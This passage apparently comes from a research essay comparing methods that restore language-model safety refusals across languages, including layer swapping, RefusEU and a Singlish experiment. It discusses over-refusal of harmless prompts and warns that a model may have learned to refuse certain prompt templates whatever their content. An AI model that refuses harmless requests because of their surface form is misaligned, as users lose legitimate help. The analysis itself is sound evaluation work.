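Most of these repairs carry over an English or international idea of harm. Layer swapping transfers what a model learned from 2,000 English examples, and pathway training uses translated English requests. RefusEU is partly local, because language models wrote its prompts directly in each language, sometimes in slang or dialect. But all 12 languages share one list of 14 hazards, taken from Meta's safety classifier. That list works for bomb-making or insurance fraud but is less useful for local harms like those in the Thai-specific prompts of *ThaiSafetyBench*.

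The Singlish experiment comes closest to restoring local judgement. Its toxic and harmless prompts came from the same online communities, so the model could not do well just by refusing slang. Still, the model's 1.0% refusal rate on harmless prompts may make it look better than it is. Lim and colleagues used 21 conversational templates for the toxic posts but dropped 10 of them for the harmless posts because those templates drew unsafe replies. The model could therefore have learned to refuse some templates whatever the post said. Members of the same team also built the toxicity classifier. Refusals probably transfer more easily to Singlish than to Thai or Basque because Singlish is closer to English.

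A developer with a small budget would probably do best to transfer refusals for harms that are much the same everywhere and have native speakers work on the rest. The speakers would need to write both harmful and harmless examples, using the same topics, slang and prompt formats for both. None of these experiments tested that combination on a model adapted with raw text.
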